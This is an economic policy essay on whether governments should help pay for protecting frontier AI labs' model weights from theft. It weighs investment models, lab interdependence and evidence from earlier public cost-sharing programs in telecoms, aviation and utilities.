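Even a company that counted every loss would not try to eliminate all risk, because each further reduction costs more than the last. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled where a company should stop. Without added protection, the expected loss is vL, where v is the chance that an attack succeeds and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attack. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

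Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad classes of relationship between spending and risk, the best amount to spend on security is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. In a simple case, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so spending z reduces the chance of a loss from v to v × e^(–kz), where k measures how well protection works. If the loss would be L, the best amount to spend is ln(kvL)/k. Divided by the expected loss, vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL is the saving from the first dollar spent. This ratio is highest when x is about 2.7, where it equals 1/e, the 37 percent limit. If protection works better than it does at that point, the company needs less of it. If x is below 1, the best amount is zero.

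In the worked example, the lab's expected loss before the upgrade is 20 percent of $3 billion, or $0.6 billion, so the 37 percent limit would be about $0.22 billion. For society, the expected loss is $6 billion and the limit is about $2.2 billion. The $1 billion upgrade therefore costs far more than the lab should spend for its own sake, but well under what society should spend.

The limit is only a rough guide for frontier labs. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model. They also assumed that a company can buy security in small amounts, each helping a little, but much of SL5 requires large single purchases such as a new building. Under other assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss.

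Another of their results may matter more here. Under some of their assumptions, extremely vulnerable information costs too much to be worth protecting. A lab that a top intelligence service could rob almost at will might therefore make a sound commercial decision by concentrating on stopping criminals. Its weakness against states would not by itself prove that it spends too little.

### When one lab's security depends on another's

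A foreign state that wants a frontier model needs to steal only one. Suppose three labs have models of similar quality, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Halving the risk at all three labs would reduce that to 14 percent, while making one lab perfectly secure would reduce it only to 19 percent.

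This also reduces the value of the upgrade in the worked example. If two rivals have equally good models and each has a 20 percent chance of having its model stolen, a thief has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one of them anyway. If a second theft adds no further harm to outsiders, the upgrade's total benefit falls from $4.5 billion to about $3 billion, which would still make it worth buying.

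Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares several ways people's efforts can combine. If safety depends on their total effort, as when they build a wall together, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and the total is always too low. If safety depends on the weakest link, nobody benefits from doing more than the least careful member.

However, weakest-link systems do not always lead to underspending. Varian shows that identical members can settle on the level that is best for the group, no matter how many there are. But he counts only the group's own gains and losses, so three identical labs could agree on the level of security that suited them and still leave the public underprotected. If the labs differ, the one with the least to gain from security sets the level for everyone, and improving security at the others won't help much.

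Kunreuther and Heal examine a different link, in which one company's carelessness can hurt another company that has protected itself. Their main example is an airline that screens its own luggage but accepts transferred bags from an airline that doesn't. In their two-company example, protection costs 185. An unprotected company has a 20 percent chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000. An unprotected neighbor adds a 10 percent chance of the same loss, but a company can suffer the loss only once. The table gives each company's expected cost.

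| | The other company buys protection | The other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| This company buys protection | 185 | 285 |
| This company does not | 200 | 280 |

Each company's costs are lower if it makes the same choice as the other, whether that is to buy protection or go without. Both may therefore end up unprotected at a cost of 280 each, even though each would pay only 185 if both bought protection.

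By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a small fine or subsidy of just over 5 per company would solve this problem by making protection the better choice whatever the other company does. Both have the same effect on behavior, but the government has to pay the subsidy, while a company that complies never pays the fine. The companies could also solve the problem themselves, for instance through an industry association that requires its members to adopt protection.

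Labs are linked in similar ways. They share suppliers, and Ladish recounts how Chinese spies obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. A stolen copy of one lab's model could also compete with another lab's products. Nobody has measured how strong these links are, so it is unclear whether a small intervention would be enough.

Protecting one target sometimes only shifts the danger to another. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks one of several identical houses at random. If one owner puts up a sign about a new alarm, the burglar robs a neighbor instead, and the number of burglaries stays the same. Because the alarm protects its owner at a neighbor's expense, owners may spend more on alarms than is good for the neighborhood. A lab that makes itself a harder target than its rivals could similarly divert attackers to them. This matters less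 if a state can attack all the labs at once, but it is a reason not to assume that every externality leads to underspending.

### What the labs have done without public money

The labs have spent more on security as the danger has grown. Ladish recalled that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was two people working part time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. Constantin reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's head of corporate security, appointed in August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

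Some of this could be a response to investors. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had tried to get jobs at the company and would probably keep trying. A company that has told shareholders about a danger will find it harder to explain why it did nothing. Still, hiring staff and installing turnstiles costs little compared with building a new data center, and doesn't slow research much.

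Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is stronger evidence, because the company gave up time. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. The decision is a counterexample to the claim that competition rules out any security measure that requires a sacrifice. But security was only one of the motives, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the model meets safety standards.

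Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests why a company might act this way. Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top," in which good practices attract talented staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he proposes legislation, so he does not expect good examples to be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough.

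The race to the top may work better for practices that outsiders can see. Job candidates can easily find out whether a company publishes safety research, but not whether it limits how fast data can leave its servers, which the company has good reason not to tell them.

Published commitments are less encouraging. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no commitment to specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that some developers had promised protection against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

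These documents probably understate what the labs do, since the security reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI at or near SL3. Companies may avoid promising security they might fail to deliver. But SL3 is two levels below what would be needed to stop the best state hackers.

That gap does not prove underspending either, since no lab can yet train a model at SL5. The record of thefts is also inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but Ladish argues that victims never detect most attacks by states. The evidence suggests that labs buy a fair amount of security against criminals and insiders, and have started to pay for protection against states, but slowly and mostly where it takes them little time.

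### What a theft adds when copies are months behind

The case for intervention is weaker if a theft does little harm to outsiders, and competitors can already catch up without stealing models. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by around eight months. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Someone who steals a model today might be able to download a comparable one for free within a year.

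Distillation is one reason the gap is so short. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing power than the original needed. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this could add about seven months to the American lead. That would extend the lead from eight months to about 15, so a theft would erase almost twice as much time. Blocking distillation without improving security would therefore give rivals more reason to steal the weights.

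Suppose that the $27 billion loss to outsiders in the worked example corresponds to an eight-month lead and shrinks in proportion to it. With a three-month lead, outsiders would lose about $10 billion, and the upgrade would avoid an expected loss of almost $2 billion in total, still more than its $1 billion price. With a one-month lead, the avoided loss would be slightly less than the price.

But some of the harm doesn't depend on the lead over China. A flaw that a foreign state plants in a model could do as much damage in wartime even if China had equally good models. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so competitors can't use it to copy an unreleased model. And a copy made from answers may lack some of the original's abilities. Brundage noted that DeepSeek's R1, which some people suspected was distilled from OpenAI's o1, did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

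A lead of a few months can matter a lot. IFP estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which gave the United States about four months to fix the software weaknesses that such a model could find. Theft of the model would have taken that time away. If a stolen model could do AI research by itself, the harm might grow over time rather than fade as others caught up.

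The harm also depends on how many chips the thief has. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. That would limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run, though espionage or weapons research might not need many. The loss to people outside the company could range from modest to enormous, depending mostly on what the model can do.

### Whether money can stop a top intelligence service

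Companies also spend too little only if spending more would make them more secure. Some people, whom Brundage half-jokingly calls "security doomers", think that AI companies cannot keep out the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their case seriously. An attacker needs only one of many possible ways in. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program reportedly cost about $1 billion, and it succeeded even though Iran had taken great care to protect the site. Even the US government failed to stop China from stealing millions of security clearance files.

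Pessimists also argue that strict secrecy could destroy the lead it is meant to protect, because labs could lose researchers who can't get clearances and their work depends on open conversation. If a country keeps its lead by moving fast, security that slows it down may do more harm than a theft.

Brundage replies that the labs should give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the most capable models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. If the network let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy the model, and the lab would have time to notice. A busy public service has to send out far more data than that, so Brundage would also let through only messages of an approved type and volume.

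He cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure internet traffic as precedents. Both are constantly in use or ready for use, and their owners have largely kept them safe. The goal is to make stealing the weights cost more than training a similar model. This gets easier as training becomes more expensive, but a state that lacks the chips to train its own model might still prefer to steal at almost any price.

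RAND's conclusions support Brundage on running finished models and the pessimists on training them.

Security can be worth buying even if it does not stop every attack. Ladish points out that states can break into almost any target but must choose which ones to attack, because previously unknown software flaws are expensive to find and may become useless once a victim notices them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a game between an attacker and a defender. In many cases, the defender's best choice is to invest in security and accept that attacks will still be worthwhile for the attacker. With one set of costs, the attacker succeeds a third of the time even when the defender spends the ideal amount. Deterring all attacks is the best choice only when either finding or fixing weaknesses is cheap enough.

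Cheaper tools could therefore do what a larger budget for existing tools would not, which favors public spending on research. Subsidies for full SL5 facilities are harder to justify with present knowledge. The $1 billion upgrade in the worked example pays for itself if it reduces the chance of theft by at least 3.3 percentage points. A $20 billion facility that reduced the chance by 15 points would be worth building only if a theft would cost society more than $133 billion. The theft of a very capable model might cost that much, but a government would first need evidence that the facility would prevent it.

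## What happened when governments shared the cost of private security

No government has yet run a cost-sharing program for frontier labs, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other industries. The US and Israeli governments have split security costs with private companies in several ways since the 1960s, and official auditors have examined some of the results.

### Nuclear plants and attacks by an enemy state

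US law separates a company's duty from the state's most clearly at nuclear power plants. Under rule 10 CFR 50.13 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, a company that wants to build or run a reactor does not have to add protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The rule dates from 1967, after a Florida resident argued that two planned reactors near Miami needed protection against an attack from Cuba.

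Operators do have to stop the lesser attacks described in the NRC's "design basis threat," including a cyberattack and an assault by a small group of well-armed, well-trained people, possibly with an insider's help. The NRC sets its requirements by assessing how vulnerable the plants are and how much harm an attack could do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Operators pay for the guards, fences and weapons, and their fees cover most of the NRC's budget. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

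At a lab, a similar line would probably fall around SL3. The company would pay for protection up to that level, and the government would deal with hostile intelligence services. Nuclear operators are therefore a weaker precedent for making labs pay than they first appear, because operators aren't required to defend against the kind of attackers who matter most in the debate about AI.

The nuclear rule excuses the operator but gives no one else money or a specific task. That works because the armed forces already defend the country around the plant. After September 2001, for example, the NRC left active defense against hijacked airliners to the military and other federal agencies. Nobody outside a lab's network can reliably intercept a hacker, so the lab has to build protection against a state into its own systems. If the law merely excused it from doing so, the weights would stay exposed.

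It would also be hard to divide a lab's security costs by type of attacker, because the same access controls stop both criminals and spies, and a lab may never learn who broke in. A government could more easily pay for the measures that SL4 and SL5 add to SL3, such as hardware limits on outgoing data.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small American phone companies had legally bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE before the government decided that the equipment threatened national security. Congress then created a program to reimburse the phone companies for removing and replacing it.

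Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion, in 2020. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), so the appropriation covered less than 40 percent of the approved costs. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. Carriers with up to two million customers had priority and could then claim their full approved costs. Level 3, a larger company, got what was left, less than 30 percent of its estimate.

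Most carriers had until May 2026 to finish. By June, carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in the FCC's December report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Work sped up once carriers could count on full payment, though the deadline probably also helped. By late May the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had originally provided. The shortfall still mattered, because a carrier takes a large risk if it starts replacing a network without knowing who will pay for the rest.

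Carriers still faced other delays after the program was fully funded. About 35 percent reported trouble getting equipment in their latest updates, twice the share of six months earlier. Around 15 percent were short of workers, and 11 percent had problems with permits or site access. SL5 needs hardware that is scarcer than phone equipment, and some of it does not exist yet, so a large appropriation could go unspent for years.

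The FCC controlled the spending closely. It compared claims with a catalog of typical prices and checked whether the new equipment did the same job as the old, which made it harder for carriers to charge the public for upgrades. A carrier that broke the rules and did not correct the problem had to repay everything. Fewer than one in a thousand payments were improper. But the FCC's performance targets cover only how quickly it handles claims and how well it avoids improper payments, not whether the networks became harder to attack. Counting the removed equipment is a reasonable substitute for measuring security when the equipment is the danger, but a lab has no single component whose removal would keep spies out.

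The statute also limits the program to carriers with 10 million or fewer customers, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*. The leading labs are much larger companies and can afford to start work before the government pays them.

In September 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies. The winning bids totaled $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Wireless companies therefore supplied much of the cash, although the government could have spent the auction revenue on something else.

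### Making phone networks ready for wiretaps

The FCC had a list of the equipment it wanted removed, but an earlier program for phone companies began without an agreed standard. In 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required carriers to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps, which new technology was making harder. Congress authorized $500 million to modify equipment installed by January 1, 1995. Carriers generally had to pay to modify newer equipment themselves.

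The FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of the switches in landline networks had active wiretap software after ten years, when more than $450 million had been spent. The estimate appears in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Five landline carriers gave the auditors their own figures, which differed sharply on either side of the 1995 cutoff.

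| Switches at the five carriers | Who had to pay under the law | Ready for wiretaps |
|---|---|---|
| Installed by January 1995 | The government | 1,624 of 4,135 (39 percent) |
| Installed later | Normally the carrier | 1,285 of 1,285 (100 percent) |

Carriers told the auditors they were waiting for the FBI's money before finishing work on the older switches. The table probably overstates how much it mattered who paid. Older switches may have been harder to convert, and the law treated them as compliant unless the FBI agreed to pay. The FBI had also bought software that carriers could use on switches of any age. Even so, carriers had little reason to begin work that the government had promised to fund, and no deadline forced them to.

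The auditors attributed the delay in landline networks mainly to the dispute over technical standards. The FBI published its requirements in 1996. The industry's own standard followed in 1997 and left out nine capabilities that the Justice Department wanted. In 1998, four years after the law passed, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that no carrier had modified any equipment and that the FBI had paid nothing. The FCC required six of the nine missing capabilities in 1999, the industry went to court, and the FCC confirmed its decision only in 2002.

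The FBI eventually paid manufacturers about $452 million for software. Buying it for the whole country lowered the price, but carriers still had to activate it. A later audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), found that the FBI had paid just $4.5 million to two carriers, Verizon and BellSouth, to do so. Congress then took back more than $40 million, which ended plans for further agreements.

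The 2008 audit also describes a survey of 258 carriers, which found that nearly 40 percent of their 3,858 switches could not deliver a proper wiretap. On about four in five of those switches, the software was installed and active, but the staff did not know how to use it. An SL5 program could fail in the same way if the government bought secure chips and buildings while the lab neglected training or let its researchers work around the controls.

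Nobody could say whether the money was well spent, because the FBI accepted the two carriers' certificates without testing the switches, and the carriers did not record how often they used each switch for surveillance. Systems built for government access can also attract spies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

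### Airport screening before and after September 2001

From 1973 to 2001, federal rules required US airlines to screen passengers, and the airlines hired security companies to do it. The pay was so low that screeners could often earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000), by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that staff turnover at 19 large airports averaged more than 125 percent a year. In government tests, screeners missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987.

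The government could fine an airline for missing a test object, but airlines still bought cheap screening. A security mandate for AI labs could have a similar result if the penalties were small. GAO also visited five countries where the government or the airport was responsible for screening. Screener turnover was lower in all five than in the United States, and in a joint test, one country's screeners found objects at more than twice the American rate. GAO could not tell which difference explained these results, because screeners in most of these countries also had better pay and longer training.

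After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made screening a federal job at nearly every airport. Passengers now pay a $5.60 fee for each one-way trip. In fiscal 2024 the fees covered about $3.5 billion of the $9.8 billion the TSA spent on aviation security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025).

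The passenger fees would have covered more if Congress had not redirected part of the revenue. Jacobson and Weyand (2026) report that $1.64 billion of the fees had to go toward reducing the federal debt in fiscal 2026. During a partial government shutdown early that year, screeners worked without pay while passengers kept paying the fee, because the law barred the government from using the diverted money for wages. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) puts the total diverted since 2014 at roughly $15 billion, and some of its members have introduced a bill to reserve the revenue for security.

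A similar charge could make AI users pay for the labs' protection. One percent of Anthropic's projected revenue would be $190 million a year, enough to pay for RAND's enterprise-scale inference facility within two years. The law would have to reserve the money for security, or Congress might spend it on something else.

Airlines also had to pay a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000. The industry had earlier estimated that cost at $1 billion, and the TSA expected $750 million. Once their fees depended on the figure, the airlines reported $319 million. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) put the most likely amount at $448 million, and the TSA raised the fees of 34 airlines. Labs would have the same reason to report low figures if they had to maintain their existing security spending, but would gain from reporting high ones if they were reimbursed for a share of their costs.

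It is hard to tell how much safer the change made flying. In 2003 GAO found little information on how well the federal screeners detected dangerous objects. GAO reported in 2006 that the TSA had since collected data through undercover tests. Better pay did help keep staff. After raises in July 2023, the share of screeners leaving each year fell from nearly 20 percent to about 11 percent. But the Congressional Research Service cites a study in which aviation security from 2005 to 2014 cost 16 to 17 percent more per passenger in the United States than in Canada, where a government-backed corporation does the screening.

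### Israel's payments to its airlines

Israel pays nearly all of its airlines' security costs. Terrorists have attacked El Al, the country's largest airline, because it is Israeli, and the government requires security measures that foreign competitors do not need. In 2008 these measures cost Israeli airlines $105 million a year, according to Port2Port's *Mofaz to vote against budget* (2008). El Al had given up exclusive rights on some routes in return for more government support, but the Finance Ministry refused to pay.

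Israel covered 80 percent of its airlines' security costs until 2013, when airline workers went on strike over an agreement that opened the country's market to European competitors. The government ended the strike by raising its share to 97.5 percent, which cost about $20 million more a year (JNS's *Israeli airlines end strike as government agrees to pay 97.5 percent*). The Finance Ministry said security costs would otherwise make El Al less competitive, according to Skift's *El Al Resumes Operations After Reaching Government Deal on Security* (2013). American labs could make the same argument about Chinese rivals with looser security.

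Under the *EU-Israel Air Transport Agreement*, Israel's payments for airline security do not count as a subsidy if they cover only the necessary cost of extra measures that Israel requires and European airlines do not have to take. Israel must also identify these costs and report the total and its own share every year. A government could apply the same test to labs by paying only for measures that it orders and that go beyond normal industry practice. This would exclude much of what a lab would have spent anyway.

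But the state kept paying most of El Al's security costs after the airline became highly profitable. In March 2025, after a record annual profit of about $500 million, El Al agreed to let the state's share fall to 95 percent and then in steps to 92.5 percent in 2029. Globes' *El Al agrees to shoulder higher security costs* reports that El Al expected to pay $5–10 million a year, and no more than $13 million before inflation and small scheduled increases. The state will therefore bear most of any large overrun. In return, El Al wanted permission to pay dividends, which the state had not allowed since 2017. In January 2026 it announced a dividend of about $100 million, according to Globes' *El Al to pay first dividend since 2017*.

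A security payment can also serve as a bailout. During the pandemic, the Israeli government agreed to pay El Al $210 million in advance for 20 years of security officers' tickets, with no adjustment if the number of tickets changed. ch-aviation's *Israeli govt approves aid scheme for El Al, Israir* describes the payment as part of a bailout that was "ostensibly" for security.

No one has successfully hijacked an El Al plane since 1968, but that record cannot show how much the division of costs contributed. The best evidence is *Security of International Civil Aviation from and to Israel* (2024), an audit by Israel's State Comptroller, but a parliamentary subcommittee withheld most of it from the public. The published part recommends reviewing who is responsible for aviation security and how to allocate the resources, since some of the government decisions behind the system date from the 1970s.

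### Incentives for utilities and free services for contractors

A government can also let a company recover security costs from its customers. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, offered utilities this option in Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment*. A utility that voluntarily adopts certain security measures, or joins a program for sharing threat information, can treat some of the expense as an investment and earn a return on it. The utility must then report its purchases each year, according to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*.

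The offer had little success at first. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (September 2024), a law firm newsletter, concluded that FERC had not yet achieved its main aim. FERC had chosen a compromise between competing proposals and dropped a more generous bonus, so the reward may have been too small to change the utilities' plans. Unlike a utility, a lab has no regulator setting its prices, so it can already charge more for security if its customers are willing to pay.

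The NSA gives defense contractors some free security services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning for weaknesses visible from the internet. These services probably help a small supplier much more than a frontier lab, which can buy similar tools.

### Why some programs worked better than others

The programs differed in what the government had settled before it paid, and in how it checked the results.

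| Program | Standard before payment | What the public money covered | Did users pay? | What officials checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes | Nothing at the plant | Yes, partly through electricity prices | Guards' performance in mock attacks |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Yes | Replacement, once | Not directly | Equipment removed, payments |
| Wiretaps | No | Mostly software | Not for the public share | Carriers' own reports |
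| US airports since 2001 | Yes | Mostly running costs | Yes, about 35 percent | Undercover tests |
| Israeli airlines | Yes | Mostly running costs | Only for the airlines' share | Costs, audits that are mostly secret |
| Utilities | Yes | Nothing directly | Yes, through electricity rates | Spending |

The two phone programs suggest that a government should agree on a standard before it buys equipment. Carriers replacing Huawei equipment knew what to do once the money arrived, while the FBI and the carriers spent years arguing about the requirements for a wiretap system. The draft SL5 standard is still changing, so a government that paid for full-scale facilities now could repeat the FBI's mistake. It could fund SL3 and much of SL4 with less risk, because engineers already know how to do most of that work.

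Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes and reached a similar conclusion. The successful ones had a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and the power to enforce it. Regimes weak in any of these areas had more security gaps.

A government can stop paying for equipment once it has been replaced, but guards and screeners must be paid every year. SL5 would involve both kinds of cost, and a lab would need vetting, monitoring and test attacks for as long as it had weights worth stealing. A single grant for a building wouldn't cover those recurring costs. An ongoing payment would, but Israel's experience suggests that it may be hard to withdraw from a company that no longer needs it.

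Among these programs, only the nuclear rules both define an attacker and require regular tests of whether the defense would stop it. The quarterly test attacks in Nevo's plan could do the same for labs. Officials would have to keep the details secret, as the TSA does with its test results, but could report them to a congressional committee that decides on the funding.

### Where AI labs differ

There are only a few frontier labs, and each would need custom work. The FCC could compare nearly 58,000 claims with a catalog of ordinary prices, but no such catalog could exist for the first SL5 training site. The FBI had a similar problem when it bought wiretap software. At least one manufacturer would not disclose its actual development costs, and the auditors could not tell whether the prices were reasonable.

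Partial success would also be worth less with AI labs than with phone networks. Each carrier that removes Huawei equipment makes its own customers safer even if other carriers are late, but a spy kept out of one lab can target another.

AI technology also changes faster than telecommunications equipment. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider paying for upgrades to landline switches because communications had changed so much since 1994. Replacing Huawei equipment has taken more than five years and is still incomplete. In that time a lab would go through several generations of models, and a building designed for today's chips might not suit the chips the lab needed by the end.

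The programs paid for equipment, software and staff, but did not have to compensate companies for falling behind in research. An auditor could hardly check a lab's claim for that loss, because nobody can observe how fast the lab would have worked without the security restrictions.

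## Would public money replace private spending or encourage carelessness?

The phone carriers that waited for the FBI's money show that a promise of public funding can change what a company does with its own. Economists distinguish two such effects. Crowding out happens when the state pays for security that the company would have bought anyway. Moral hazard happens when the company takes less care, or more risk, because the state shares the loss or is expected to step in. Crowding out wastes public money but leaves the lab as safe as it would have been, while moral hazard can leave it less safe than if the government had done nothing.

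### Two companies and one extra upgrade

A $1 billion upgrade is worth $0.45 billion to Company A, the lab in the earlier worked example, so A needs $0.55 billion from the government to break even. Company B faces the same choice but would lose $8 billion if someone stole its model. The upgrade cuts the chance of theft by 15 percentage points, which is worth $1.2 billion to B, so B buys it without help. Suppose the government pays each company $0.55 billion.

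| In billions of dollars | Company A | Company B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's spending without the subsidy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsidy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Company's spending with the subsidy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Extra upgrades (number) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The government pays $1.1 billion and gets one extra upgrade. Only A's upgrade counts as additionality, the security that a company would not have bought without support. The program can still be worthwhile, because A's upgrade spares outsiders an expected loss of $4.05 billion (15 percent of $27 billion). Even if six companies like B took the money for every one like A, outsiders would gain slightly more than the $3.85 billion the government paid, but with seven like B the payments would exceed the gain.

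Spending figures can also mislead. In the table, half the money has no effect, yet private spending falls by only $0.1 billion, so a study of the totals would find little crowding out.

A government that could tell the companies apart would pay only A. But they differ in how much a theft would cost them, which depends on their customers, their plans and how long they expect to stay ahead. B knows these things better than any official does, and it gains $0.55 billion by posing as A. It might even delay a planned upgrade so that it seems to need help. Past spending is also a poor guide, because paying only the labs that had spent little would reward neglect.

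A smaller subsidy can be worse value than a larger one. A 30 percent tax credit would lower the price of the upgrade to $0.7 billion, which is still more than A gains from it. A would do nothing, B would collect $0.3 billion, and the public would get no extra security.

### What happened when governments paid for company research

Nobody has measured whether public money crowds out private spending on AI security, but economists have studied the same question for decades in research and development (R&D). In their usual model, a company ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. A grant for a project the company would have funded anyway only frees the company's own money. The grant increases total R&D spending if it pays for a project the company would otherwise have skipped, or if the company lacks the cash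 to fund every profitable project.

Governments should support projects that are valuable to the public but unattractive to the company. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) explains that governments often don't, because officials want a high success rate and the projects most likely to succeed are often the ones a company would have paid for itself.

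David and colleagues surveyed 33 sets of results and found that public money on balance replaced private spending in 11 of them. The share was higher in studies of individual firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). The lower figure is not very reassuring, because a promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. David and colleagues declined to draw a single conclusion from such different studies.

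The most discouraging result they describe is from Wallsten's study of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives federal research grants to small American firms. Wallsten found that the grants displaced the firms' own research spending almost dollar for dollar, but this finding is based on only 81 publicly traded companies.

Howell later tested the Energy Department's part of the same program with a better method. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many will win, so firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) used data on 7,436 applicants and found that a first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 percent. The published version, *Financing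 Innovation* (Howell 2017), also found that the award roughly doubled the chance of venture capital, so private investors followed the public money rather than withdrawing because of it.

The grants worked because they paid for prototypes that young companies could show to investors. A leading AI lab doesn't have trouble raising money, so the results for larger firms and larger grants are more relevant, and less encouraging. Follow-up grants of $1 million had almost no measurable effect. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of her research, Howell writes that the grants seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them.

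European studies found a similar divide:

- In the Czech Republic, each unit of subsidy to small and medium-sized firms led to about 2.3 units of extra research spending, but subsidies to large firms crowded out private money, according to Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*
- In Britain, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, found that investment subsidies created jobs only in small firms, while large companies took the money "without increasing activity."
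- In Spain, very large manufacturers spent less of their own money on research as their subsidies grew (Sancho-Bosch and Huergo, in *When More Is Not Better*).

*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, which pools 52 studies published since 2000, finds that, averaged across firms of all sizes, subsidies neither crowd out private investment nor substantially increase it. A dollar of subsidy therefore seems to buy roughly a dollar of extra research.

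Companies can also spend the money on something else. Boeing and Peters (2024) estimate that 42 percent of the Chinese firms that received research subsidies between 2001 and 2011 used them for other purposes, which cut the policy's effectiveness by more than half. In the United States, Howell and her coauthors found that tax credits for early investors in start-ups went partly to deals that would have happened anyway, including investments by company insiders and founders' relatives. A lab could label part of the cost of an ordinary data center as security spending. An inspector can check that a shielded room exists, but would find it harder to check whether an engineer spent the year on security or on making training faster.

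### How much a lab would have spent anyway

Leading labs resemble the large firms in these studies in size and access to capital, so they should also use much of the public money to replace their own spending. But those firms expected to profit from their research. A lab gains much less from stopping a spy who would use its model in secret, and public money cannot displace spending that the lab was never going to make.

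The risk of crowding out therefore depends on the level of protection. If Ladish is right that commercial incentives are very unlikely to take labs to SL5, a subsidy for the measures that only SL5 requires would displace little private spending, while a subsidy for SL3 would mostly pay for things the labs are already buying. But the protection that engineers know best how to build is also the protection that labs are most likely to pay for themselves. SL4 may be the best compromise, since much of the technology exists and few labs seem ready to buy all of it.

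A fall in private spending on shared research can be a good sign. Irwin and Klenow, cited by David and colleagues, found that American chipmakers spent less on research after joining a government-backed consortium, and suggested that they no longer had to duplicate one another's work. If five labs each planned to design the same device for limiting outgoing data, a consortium that designed it once would reduce their combined spending without making any of them less secure.

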